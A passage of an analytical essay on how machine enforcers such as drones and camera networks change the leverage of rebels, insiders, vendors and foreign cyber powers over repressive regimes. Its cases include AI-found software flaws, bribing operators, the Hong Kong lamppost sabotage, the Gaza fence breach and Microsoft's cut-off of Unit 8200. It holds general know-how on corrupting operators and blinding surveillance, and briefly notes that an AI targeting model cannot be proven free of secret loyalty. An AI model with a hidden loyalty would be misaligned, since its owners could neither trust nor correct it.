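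Repairing flaws takes much longer than finding them. The Next Web reported in June that organisations had patched only 14% of the more than 10,000 critical flaws found with Mythos. According to Axios, this is partly because staff have to test a patch in case it crashes the system, and many fixes mean taking the system offline. That is awkward for an office and worse for a border patrol, whose commander may have to choose between flying drones with a known flaw and grounding them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups that repair open-source software, which many products share.

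Repressive governments will benefit unevenly. One that buys from a careful vendor only has to install updates to get software with fewer flaws. Iran, which uses pirated copies of Windows, will benefit less. It can still use GLM-5.3 to defend its own systems, but its opponents can use the same model.

### Software that comes with a proof

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. For some software, engineers can write a mathematical proof that the program behaves as its specification requires on every possible input. A small checking program then verifies each step of the proof. Such proofs are the most direct technical route to a machine that no outsider can turn.

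DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested verified software on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the critical software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Both used seL4, a verified operating-system core that keeps programs on the same computer apart. DARPA paid a red team of experts to attack the aircraft. At the start of the programme, the team could take over the quadcopter. After the rebuild, the same kind of attack failed, even though the team had six weeks and access to the source code. On the helicopter, the team started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. It could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls.

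This was a strong result against attackers who had been given a head start, but the attack was six weeks' work by one team, far less than a great power could put into one. The proofs covered the most critical software and assumed that the hardware worked as described. They offered no protection against a jammed radio, a stolen password or an operator who takes a bribe. HACMS also came before drones that choose targets with large AI models. Engineers can specify that a camera program must not access the flight controls, but nobody knows how to write a full specification for recognising a smuggler, so nobody can prove that a model does it correctly or that it has no secret loyalty.

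Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. The original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while a modern drone can carry millions. AI may change this, since a proof checker rejects faulty proofs and the user doesn't need to trust the model that wrote them. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft and several universities presented AutoVerus, which used language models to write correct proofs for more than 90% of 150 small programming tasks. Proving a whole drone's software is a much bigger job, and somebody still has to state correctly what the drone must never do. But AI is quickly getting better at the kind of work that has kept these proofs rare.

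### When AI spreads the ability to turn machines

AI gives weak groups a way into a regime's machines if the regime repairs them more slowly than open-weight models catch up, companies keep publishing such models, and the group lacked only skill. AI can stand in for a rebel group's absent engineers, but it can't give the group legal cover or a tap on the telephone network. Neglected camera networks and government databases meet these conditions today, so weak groups will probably succeed there first, mostly by taking data.

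If a fleet's owner patches promptly, AI instead gives the advantage to whoever has the leading model. They can exploit each new flaw for a few weeks or months, and by the time others find it, the owner has fixed it. The effect would grow if AI companies kept their strongest models to themselves. AI labour could also let a great power carry out more of its most demanding operations, including some against small dictatorships that weren't worth the effort before. This would help the dictatorships' opponents only if the great power wanted to help them.

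AI could leave outsiders unable to carry out such attacks if a regime had proofs for all the software that matters, trustworthy hardware and a model it had built and checked itself. Only a country with its own advanced AI and chip industries could come close, and it would still face the unsolved problem of checking the model. If a regime imported verified drones, the proof might guarantee that a drone accepts only updates carrying the right signature, but a vendor that holds the signing key could still change what the drone does.

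## Cheap routes that remain: people near the machines, and disabling them

Even a drone with proven software needs people to hold its keys, fly it, repair it and read the data it sends back. A weak outsider may be able to get what it needs from one of these people without hacking. Or it may break the drone instead of trying to control it.

### Working on the people who are left

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in security and AI to rate the ways outsiders might steal an AI company's technical know-how. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The researchers also held eight longer interviews. One group of methods, human intelligence, targets people instead of computers. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction, getting an agent hired and coaxing out secrets in conversation. The experts rated these methods as highly feasible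 for all five of RAND's attacker classes, and workshop participants consistently called them the highest-priority threat.

This is weaker evidence about bribery than it appears, because the routes the study lists as open even to amateurs include tricking employees and exploiting former staff, but not bribery. An amateur with $1,000 may not have enough to tempt an engineer. But the study's category of "bribes and cooperation" also covers people who help as a favour, out of resentment or for a cause, and they may want no money.

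The study also concerns secrets that an employee can give away in a short conversation. A patrol timetable is just as easy to pass on, so the finding probably applies well to leaks from a police or military fleet. It applies less well to taking command of the fleet, because the accomplice has to be on duty and the order may leave a record. AI researchers work in an unusually open culture, with conferences where strangers ask technical questions. A drone unit can forbid such conversations, but its technicians may be badly paid, and some may have relatives among the people they are watching.

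Insiders are a particular problem for a regime that has only moderately protected its machines. RAND did not design SL2, roughly the level of a hardened system, to stop insiders, and called them one of the biggest risks at that level. A regime could therefore keep out hobbyist hackers and still lose its camera feeds to a single unhappy technician.

China's pandemic health codes show how people with ordinary access can manipulate an automated system. A green, yellow or red code determined whether someone could travel or leave home. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Journal of Democracy, 2026). No bribery was reported, but officials who can change codes to suit their superiors could presumably also be bribed to turn a code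 green.

### Fewer operators and a second approval

The regime's obvious response is to employ fewer people near the machines, watch them constantly and keep them under guard, as a reader of Duck of Minerva imagined in a comment on Roff's article. The reader also thought remote operators would be less willing than other forces to sacrifice themselves in combat. If so, a small guard could control them.

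Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a very secure AI company might treat its staff, and a regime could copy much of it. At the fourth security level, employees report their relationships, follow strict travel rules and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice anything odd. At the fifth, some might live on site. In RAND's 2024 study, some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to a model's weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access to so few people would be harder for a drone fleet spread along a border, since it needs mechanics wherever it flies.

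Another defence is to require two people to approve any sensitive change. This doubles the cost of a bribe and also raises the risk of exposure, because each additional person approached might report the offer. Suppose an outsider approaches operators one after another, and out of every ten, one accepts, four report the offer, and five refuse but keep quiet. The quiet refusals only delay the outsider, so the outcome depends on whether an acceptance or a report comes first.

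| People who must agree | Chance of recruiting them all before anyone reports it |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Two | 4% |
| Three | 0.8% |

These odds assume that the operators decide independently, but friends often don't. If the first recruit can suggest a colleague who is as likely to accept as to report him, the chance of recruiting two rises from 4% to 10%. A regime can make this harder by changing the pairs often.

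Requiring a second approval protects only actions that need approval. A single operator can still tell an outsider what is on his screen, and a single mechanic can still leave a fault unrepaired. The rule may even help an outsider who only wants inaction. If two officers must agree before a drone fires, a smuggler has to bribe only one of them to refuse. A regime could close this gap by letting the drone fire by default and requiring two people to stop it, but it would then have to accept more of the drone's mistakes.

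### Sawing down lampposts in Hong Kong

Outsiders who can't reach the operators can attack the machines. On 24 August 2019, anti-government protesters in Hong Kong surrounded a "smart" lamppost, a new type fitted with sensors and cameras. Borak's *Why are Hong Kong protesters targeting lamp posts?* describes how some sawed at the base while others pulled on ropes, and the crowd cheered when it fell. They then opened it and posted online what they found inside, so they also learned something about the machine by disabling it.

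The protesters used cheap tools against expensive lampposts. The Standard's *HK to press ahead with the installation of smart lampposts* reports that the government planned about 400 of them at an estimated cost of HK$272 million, which works out at about HK$680,000 each. Protesters damaged about 20 that day, felling only one, and damaged another ten a few weeks later. Transit Jam's *Police sidestep smart lamppost woes with private project* (2020) reports that officials had already demanded in July that any camera functions be switched off, so the cameras were probably off when the protesters attacked them.

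They still got a concession. In December an official committee agreed to continue the project with laser and heat sensors instead of cameras, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Multi-functional Smart Lampposts Technical Advisory Ad Hoc Committee holds fifth meeting*. The committee was responding to public worries about privacy, which the damage had publicised but not caused. One supplier also left the project because of threats to the safety of its directors' families.

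The concession did not last. The government had installed more than 400 smart lampposts by December 2023, and the Digital Policy Office's *Multi-functional Smart Lampposts* now lists police cameras among their devices, with crowd management as one of the purposes. About 11,000 surveillance cameras were in use across the city at the end of 2025. The government plans 60,000, and the police chief hopes to add facial recognition in 2026 or 2027, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026).

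### Blinding the Gaza fence

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, disabled much more dangerous machines when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The attack shows what a weaker force can do to an automated border, though it is not an example of restraining repression, because Hamas fighters used the opening to massacre civilians. The barrier was about 40 miles long and had cameras, underground sensors and machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control. Israel had completed a billion-dollar upgrade to it in 2021.

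Drones that sell online for as little as $6,500 carried explosives to the cameras, communications equipment and guns, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Middle East Institute adds that snipers shot at cameras and that jamming kept the army's local headquarters from sending an alert. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, estimates that the drones damaged systems worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

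The drones' contribution to the fence's failure is harder to determine. PBS's *Failure at the Fence* verified videos of attacks on at least two of the gun towers but could not establish from the footage how badly the towers were damaged. Three of the seven surveillance balloons were already out of service. At least one gun tower fired on the attackers. The army's former head of fence administration blamed a design in which one control system ran the whole area. After Hamas cut it, helicopter crews had nobody on the ground to tell them which people were attackers.

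The operation also required much more than cheap drones. Hamas had trained for it on mock-ups of Israeli positions, and it sent more than a thousand fighters through about 30 gaps under cover of thousands of rockets. A small group with the same drones could have disabled a few towers for a while, but it would have had no army to send through.

Israel responded with more soldiers. Only four battalions had been guarding the Gaza border that morning, and by March 2024 the army planned to at least double that number and build a line of outposts, according to Mosaic's *The Israeli Army Is Fundamentally Changing How It Defends Israel* (2024). About 1,000 days after the attack, The Jerusalem Post reported that the army held about 70% of Gaza and no longer defended the country from the border line. Israel also improved its machines. One new system, which takes control of hostile drones in flight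 and steers them away, was about a week from finishing its tests when Hamas attacked. By mid-December 2023, the Hamas-controlled health ministry had counted more than 19,000 dead in Gaza from the Israeli response.

### Exploiting a machine's mistakes

A third route leaves the machines running and exploits their errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold, a score above which it flags a person. The police chase many innocent people if the threshold is low and miss real opponents if it is high.

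The problem is severe because active dissidents are rare. The article gives the example of a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. The first row of this table applies those figures to a city of a million people, which would contain 100 threats. The second row, invented for comparison, uses a higher threshold that catches 60% of the threats and flags one innocent person in a thousand.

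| Threshold | Real threats caught | Real threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| High | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 |

At the low threshold, only about one flagged person in a hundred is a real threat. The police would waste their time and anger thousands of families if they investigated everyone flagged, but if they ignored most of the alerts, they would have paid for a system they don't use.

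Opponents can exploit both kinds of error. They can stay below the threshold by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person, and some use face paint or other inputs designed to fool sensors. They can also publicise the false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the state sees everything. Once they see the system fail, their fear can turn into anger. In November 2022 Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. Beijing abandoned most of its pandemic controls within weeks, though the economy was also suffering. The authorities later detained some of the protesters.

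The article argues that better AI can't remove this dilemma. The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that, because a system that was 99.99% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people along with the 100 real threats, and most police forces could investigate 200 people. The article's other reasons are more convincing. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials supply it with data that makes them look good. Much better software would still have these problems.

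But false alarms restrain a regime only if it minds harming the innocent or fears their reaction. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves note that Iran's cameras failed to stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and that the regime survived by shooting them, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. A machine doesn't need to predict who is a dissident to fire on everybody in a square or to carry out North Korea's order to shoot at the border.

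### Compared with a soldier who defects

A soldier who changes sides can bring a weapon and inside knowledge. If he does it openly, he also signals to other soldiers that the regime may be losing. Winning over people who work near the machines, or disabling the machines, only partly replaces what a defecting soldier provides.

| Route | Weapon | Inside knowledge | Signal to other enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
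| Soldier defects openly | Usually a rifle, sometimes more | Patrols, morale, names | Strong if others hear of it |
| Operator helps in secret | Rarely, since commands may need a second approval | Images, schedules, weak points | None while it stays secret |
| Machine disabled | Usually only wreckage | Whatever the parts reveal | None to other machines |
| Machine's mistakes exploited | None | What the system fails to notice | None to other machines |

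When machines replace soldiers and police, a state's opponents can still get inside knowledge, because an operator needs nobody's approval to talk. Usable weapons are harder to get, since a captured drone, unlike a rifle, may not work without commands carrying its owner's digital signature.

The signal is the hardest thing to replace, because machines don't wait to see which side will win, the way soldiers do in Singh's account of coups. Breaking a camera sends a signal to the crowd instead, as the cheering in Hong Kong showed. A bolder crowd can make a line of policemen hesitate, but it has less effect on robots whose operators watch from another building. The comment under Roff's article adds that robots could put down protests without creating powerful symbols, partly because they can use less lethal force when no officer's life is at risk. The remaining staff would then have fewer deaths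 on their consciences.

An operator could still defect openly, and in a small workforce that might matter a great deal. If 30 people run a city's drones and five defect, part of the fleet could be grounded even if nobody follows them. The regime would know this, which is a reason to keep its operators under guard.

Smugglers therefore keep more of their old leverage than rebels do. A smuggler may need only a patrol schedule or a camera out of order for an hour, and can get either without much skill. A rebel movement trying to bring down the regime needs large numbers of enforcers to stop obeying at once, and none of these routes has yet achieved that against machines. Rebels might do better if the regime responded to sabotage as Israel did, by sending soldiers to guard the places where its machines had failed, because the rebels could then try to turn those soldiers in the old way.

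## Who would hold the new leverage, and whether they would use it against repression

Where rebels can't stop a whole fleet of machines, a vendor might stop it by ending a service, and a cyber power might stop it by breaking into the software that runs it. Which companies and governments could do this depends largely on where the regime got its machines.

### Where regimes get their machines

A regime that builds its own machines has no foreign vendor to fear, though foreign hackers can still attack them. A regime that imports everything from one country has to worry about that country's companies and about its government, which can give those companies orders. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Other regimes buy from rival countries, such as China and the United States, so that no single supplier can stop all their machines.

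The best data on who buys from whom covers facial recognition. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources behind a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news coverage for more, and had a person check each deal. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese companies had customers in 83 countries and American companies in 57.

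The study also compares what 48 strong democracies in this group bought with what the other 52 countries bought.

| Surveillance AI deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Average autocracy or weak democracy | Average strong democracy |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| From the United States | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| From all other countries | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Total | 8.5 | 18.2 |

The average autocracy or weak democracy got about a quarter of its deals from China and nearly two-thirds from countries other than the two giants, including Germany and Israel. Complete dependence on Beijing therefore doesn't seem to be the norm, although an average can hide some countries that buy only from China. A count of deals also doesn't measure how much a police force relies on each one. The researchers knew the value of only about 5% of the contracts, and some of the buyers were private companies.

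Chinese companies sell surveillance AI disproportionately to repressive governments. After allowing for wealth and distance, Beraja and colleagues found that being an autocracy or weak democracy raised a country's likelihood of importing Chinese surveillance AI by about 22 percentage points, compared with China's other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such pattern. American companies may be less open about sales to dictators, but some announce them, and China still stood out when the researchers left the United States out of the comparison.

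The timing of the sales is further evidence of motive. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. A supplier has the most leverage at such times, because the ruler needs the equipment soon, and Chinese suppliers went ahead and sold it. The purchases also tended to come as elections became less fair, though that doesn't prove the technology was the cause.

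Buying from several countries protects a regime only if one supplier's product can replace another's. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif reports on a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria spent over $470 million of that. Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the technology, and Israeli companies provided most of the other layers. The cameras were concentrated where opposition parties organise and where protests had taken place. If such a system needs both its Chinese cameras and its Israeli software, either supplier could stop it.

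Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting off a regime over the next few years, and neither influences the other.

| How the regime buys | Chance of losing the whole system | Chance of losing half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from one supplier | 10% | None |
| Half the cameras from each supplier, working separately | 1% | 18% |
| Cameras from one, the software that reads them from the other | 19% | None |

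Splitting its fleet between suppliers makes a regime much safer from a total shutdown, but splitting its system into layers from different suppliers nearly doubles its exposure. The suppliers also have to be real rivals, because two allied countries might impose sanctions in the same week, and the regime would then lose both halves of its fleet.

A ruler who buys from both China and the United States makes it harder for either government to stop his police with a shutdown, but easier for someone to spy on them. Each government may be able to see what its own country's products record, so he may be giving both a view of his capital city.

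### Countries that build their own

China makes its own drones, but its Ministry of State Security found that foreign intelligence agencies kept trying to get into the platforms that run them, according to Global Times. The break-in at an inspection platform that the ministry described in August 2026 was one of several recent security cases involving networked drones. The published account named no country. Some platforms had such loose access rules that an intruder could start with an ordinary user's account and gain access to functions that should have been off limits to that user.

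But the ministry also helped the company block the attack. A small importer may have no agency able to do that. It would have to ask the vendor or a friendly government for help, and whoever came to repair the system would get a close look at it.

A country that builds its own machines can also become dependent on the companies that make them. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that citizens have always been able to withhold their labour from a ruler's wars by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying, and that robots transfer this power to the firms that make them. SpaceX used its leverage to get a better price during the 2026 war with Iran. Severini writes that the company and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription that controlled American unmanned munitions, and that each drone ended up costing twice as much.

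A government could respond by seizing the company. Severini thinks this wouldn't work, because the company's value lies in a team that innovates quickly, and its engineers would leave for a competitor. This is a good argument about the United States, but it is weaker for a dictatorship, which can forbid the engineers to leave and imprison the owner. A ruler who has a capable arms industry and is willing to coerce it therefore has less to fear from vendors than an American president does.

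### Why secret access makes a poor threat

A cyber power that has hacked into a regime's machines can use its access, but will find it hard to threaten the regime with it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. Hacking depends on deception, so an attacker who reveals what it can do gives the target a chance to stop it.

Suppose a foreign government secretly controls the drones that a dictator uses against protesters, and warns him that it will ground them if they fire on a crowd. He has little reason to believe a vague warning, since a government with no access could send the same one. If the foreign government proves its control by landing ten drones, his engineers will know where to start looking for the flaw it used. Once they fix it, he can use the drones against protesters again.

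Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because an enemy who had seen them still couldn't stop them. Hacking tools, however, lose most of their value when others learn how they work. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it relied on within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an adversary.

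A published reward, by contrast, can influence only soldiers and rulers who have heard of it. Myanmar's generals could read the rebels' price list and watch their pilots more closely, but they had no equivalent of a software patch to stop pilots from accepting the offer. Great powers can make such offers too. In the summer of 2025 the United States doubled its bounty on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to $50 million, a hundred times what Myanmar's rebels had promised for an aircraft. American forces eventually had to seize him themselves, so even a widely known offer may fail.

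Since secret access is hard to use as a threat, its owner has reason to save it for a war or keep using it to spy. Gartzke and Lindsay describe an alleged American programme from the Cold War called Canopy Wing, known from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. It was supposed to jam Soviet communications and use computer-simulated voices to pass false orders to aircraft and submarines, which would have counted as turning the machines as well as disabling them. But the Soviet Union would soon have recovered and learned from the attack, so the plan made sense only as the opening of a massive strike. An agency that can take over a dictator's drones only once faces a similar choice, and it may not consider stopping a crackdown on protesters important enough to use up its access.

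There are exceptions. A state with a reputation for skilled hacking may make a ruler nervous without revealing anything specific. Criminals who lock a victim's files can demand money openly if paying costs less than rebuilding the system. And technicians can't reach some hardware implants in time, so an attacker could reveal one on the first day of a crisis and still have some leverage on the third. That matters for crackdowns, which can be over in days. A foreign government could also skip the warning and ground the drones while protesters were in the square. It would probably lose its access afterwards, but it might save many lives.

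Gartzke and Lindsay wrote about nuclear crises between states, so applying their reasoning to repression is an inference, but recent events fit it fairly well. Much of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while US forces raided the city and captured Maduro. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, American officials told The New York Times that cyber attacks had cut the electricity and disrupted air defence radars. Trump hinted at this only after the raid, when he credited "a certain expertise that we have". CyberScoop cautions that public evidence points to a more complicated operation with several military elements. However much hacking contributed to the blackout, the United States used its access to support a raid. Israel likewise used its access to Tehran's cameras for espionage and killing, and made no public attempt to bargain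 over how Iran treated protesters.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A government that buys a service knows before signing that the vendor can end it, and can't remove that power with a software patch. In principle, the company could therefore tell the government exactly what it must not do, and the government would have to take the warning seriously.

Microsoft ended a service in 2025 after reporters revealed how one customer was using it. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the unit was 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence service, and its system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day.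 Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to identify targets and prepare air strikes in Gaza.

A few months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) had announced the results of a review of its work for the Israeli military. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. A vendor may be able to switch off a system without knowing much about what it is used for.

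On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions for one unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said the company had relied on its own business records and had never opened the customer's files, because it protects customers' privacy. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

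The Israeli military seems to have lost little. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN that Microsoft's decision had not harmed the army's operational capabilities. Officials have a reason to say this, but other evidence supports the claim. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after it published its article, and its sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also refers to public reports that the ministry planned to use a competitor. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved large parts of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, while keeping many of their Windows and Office licences.

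Microsoft changed more than its customer did. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left after an investigation that reportedly examined whether local staff had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The company tightened its checks before signing national security contracts and gave employees an anonymous way to report concerns. These measures may prevent a similar contract in future, but there is no public sign that they reduced the surveillance of Palestinians.

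### Writing the supplier's power out of the contract

Israeli officials had worried years earlier that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts might lead a vendor to drop them. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Wire, reprinting an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reports that, according to leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of the services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted it anyway would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted these conditions.

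The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone, the company was to pay Israel a small sum based on the telephone code of the court's country. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 shekels would mean Italy, whose code is 39. Israeli officials noted that their demands might conflict with American law, in which case the company would have to break either the law or the contract.

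Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and the finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Google also says its usual terms apply to Nimbus. But The Intercept (2024) found contract language about "Adjusted Terms of Service". The finance ministry refused to show The Intercept those terms because they were confidential.

The prospect of a cut-off made Israeli officials negotiate harder and gave them a reason to choose vendors that promised not to interfere, but nothing in the documents suggests that it made anyone surveil less. Unlike a secret flaw, which gives no warning, a vendor's publicly known power to cut off service gives the customer years to prepare. A ruler who expects a company to object to his methods can do as Israel did, or buy from a supplier that has never objected.

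Israel is wealthy, and two large American competitors of its supplier were ready to take its business. A poor dictatorship might struggle to get such terms, and some services are harder to replace than storage. Severini notes that military planning software can be difficult to customise or replace without its developers. He also mentions Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use Starlink, his satellite internet service, in waters off Crimea. A cut-off at the moment of an operation leaves no time to find another supplier. But Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, so vendors don't use this power only against governments that repress their people.

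A contract also can't protect a customer from the vendor's own government. Israel could fine Google for obeying a lawful American order, but Google would have to weigh the fine against American law. The American and Chinese governments therefore probably have the most dependable power to shut off another state's systems, and whether they would use it against repression depends on their foreign policy.

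### What Washington tried in the Cold War

American covert operations offer the best-documented record of what a great power does with secret leverage. For her book *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke collected 64 covert US attempts to change another country's government between 1947 and 1989. They included assassination plots, coups, interference in elections and support for armed dissidents. According to a review of the book in War on the Rocks (2019), more than 60% of the attempts failed, most did not stay secret, and many had unintended consequences.

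O'Rourke writes, in a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, that Washington wanted to settle security disputes by installing leaders who shared its policy preferences. Freeing people from repression was not the main purpose. The target stayed in power in 39 of the 64 cases. Even where the American-backed side won, relations between the two countries did not improve as Washington had hoped.

*The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, published in Foreign Affairs in late 2025, sums up research by O'Rourke and Alexander Downes, who studies regime changes imposed by foreign powers. They report that success depended heavily on the method, with coups working better than arming dissidents or trying to kill a leader. NDTV's *A History Of US-Led Regime Changes And Their Disastrous Consequences* gives a wider figure for what tends to follow regime change.

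| What was tried or achieved | What happened |
|---|---|
| 64 covert American attempts, 1947–1989 | 25 replaced the target |
| Covert American support for dissidents in the same period | Toppled the regime in about 10% of cases |
| Leaders imposed from outside, secretly or openly | Nearly half later lost power by force |
| Forced regime changes worldwide | About a third followed by civil war within ten years |

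Some of this violence might have happened anyway, because foreign powers tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable. But Downes and O'Rourke conclude that imposed regime change makes civil war much more likely, and that failed covert attempts raise the risk of a government killing large numbers of civilians. After the United States overthrew Guatemala's elected government in 1954, the military regime that followed rounded up thousands of opponents. A 36-year civil war then killed an estimated 200,000 people.

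The coups depended on soldiers who would change sides. If machines replace those soldiers, a great power loses the covert method that has worked best for it and would need to gain control of the machines instead. That might well raise its success rate above 25 in 64, but it would not make the next government less repressive.

Downes and O'Rourke think democratic revolutions have the best chance when they come from inside a country. They argue that an opposition with broad support should turn that support into power at home, because depending on a foreign army makes it look illegitimate. This advice is sensible when the regime's soldiers are people who might listen to the opposition. Machine enforcers would make it much harder to follow, and would push opponents towards the foreign sponsors whose interventions have such a bad record.

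### Patrons and Venezuela after Maduro

Rebels and neighbouring states have not had better motives. Watts and colleagues found that states have backed rebels mainly to weaken rivals, and Hamas used its breach of the Gaza fence to massacre civilians. A great power can at least succeed where weaker groups fail. In 2019 the United States supported a popular uprising in Venezuela, but it collapsed when the army refused to defect. The following year about 60 dissidents and a few American contractors landed on the coast to capture Maduro, and his security forces quickly intercepted them. In January 2026 American forces captured him in a single raid.

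Downes and O'Rourke had warned two months earlier that an attempt to overthrow Maduro "would not end well". They underestimated American power in expecting him to be hard to remove, but their doubts about what would come next have held up better. Corrales (2026) writes in *Venezuela Needs Regime Change*, in the May/June 2026 issue of Foreign Affairs, that the United States "removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship". Maduro's former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and Washington left the repressive apparatus in place. The online version of the essay cites a count by non-governmental organisations of close to 20,000 political detentions since 2014.

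In the days after the raid, the security forces went back to cracking down on activists and journalists, while armed militias patrolled the streets and checked people's phones, as The Bulwark's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Future Is Still Up for Grabs* describes. In *After Maduro*, Pérez (2026) calls the American policy "regime management" that works through compliant insiders and the existing security apparatus, which means a patron with this policy has a use for the client's police.

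Tarre (2026) was more hopeful in *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*. He called American leverage over the new government extraordinary because it combined a credible threat of force with control of the oilfields that provide most of the country's income. Writing in February, he also pointed to opposition leaders coming home and activists returning to the streets. That is more political activity than Venezuela had under Maduro, and American pressure may be part of the reason. He and Corrales disagree more about how the United States would use its leverage than about how much it had.

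The deal Maduro offered in 2025 makes it fairly clear what Washington had wanted from him. According to Downes and O'Rourke, who cite The New York Times, he proposed to open oil and gold projects to American companies, send oil to the United States instead of China, and cut contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. Earlier talks had also dealt with the release of political prisoners. Under pressure, Maduro evidently thought he could satisfy the United States mostly with minerals and a change of alignment, though freeing some prisoners may have been part of the deal.

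One client is too few to show how patrons usually behave. Findings on foreign pressure are a little more encouraging, because aid with political conditions has some effect on regimes run by a ruling party. A patron can also tire of a client's methods. The United States backed the 1973 coup that brought Augusto Pinochet, an anti-communist general, to power in Chile, and was friendly with him for years before relations soured over his brutality.

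### Who would feel more pressure, and who less

For most regimes, replacing soldiers and police with protected machines would reduce pressure from the people nearby and make one or two distant governments more important. The net effect depends on the regime's suppliers and enemies.

| Regime | More exposed to | Less exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Builds its machines and guards them well | Rival cyber powers, mostly their spies | Smugglers, rebels and neighbours |
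| Imports nearly everything from one country | That country's vendors and government | Smugglers, rebels and neighbours |
| Buys interchangeable machines from rival countries | Several governments' spies | A shutdown by any one supplier |
| Has a powerful enemy and neglects its machines | That enemy in wartime, and activist hackers | Anyone who relied on bribing guards |

These inferences rest on few cases of machine enforcers and even fewer attempts to use them against their owners. The inferences are most secure for countries like China, which would lose little leverage over their own machines if those machines replaced people. Foreign spies would still break in, but secretly watching a drone platform, though useful in a war, is almost useless for persuading a government to release a prisoner.

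A regime that imports its machines from one country would see the largest change. Its ruler would no longer have to worry much about what a neighbour offered his border guards, but his supplier could quickly ruin him by switching the machines off. He would probably try to keep the supplier content by selling it oil, granting it a base and staying out of its rivals' camp, which would leave it little reason to act against him. His own people would then depend on a foreign government's willingness to confront him on their behalf, and the record in Venezuela and Chile gives them only modest grounds for hope.

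The supplier's home country makes some difference. Microsoft acted because journalists obtained leaks, employees complained and the company could afford to lose part of a contract. Vendors in a country without a free press are less likely to face that combination. Rulers can consider this when choosing a supplier, and trade data already shows repressive governments leaning towards China. The importers most open to pressure over human rights may therefore be less repressive governments, which still buy from companies in democracies and care what those companies think.

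A regime that can't build its own machines can best protect itself by buying from rival countries, provided that the products can replace each other. This is easier with street cameras than with the most advanced AI models, which fewer companies can supply. As enforcement comes to depend on such models, more regimes may find that they have few alternative suppliers.

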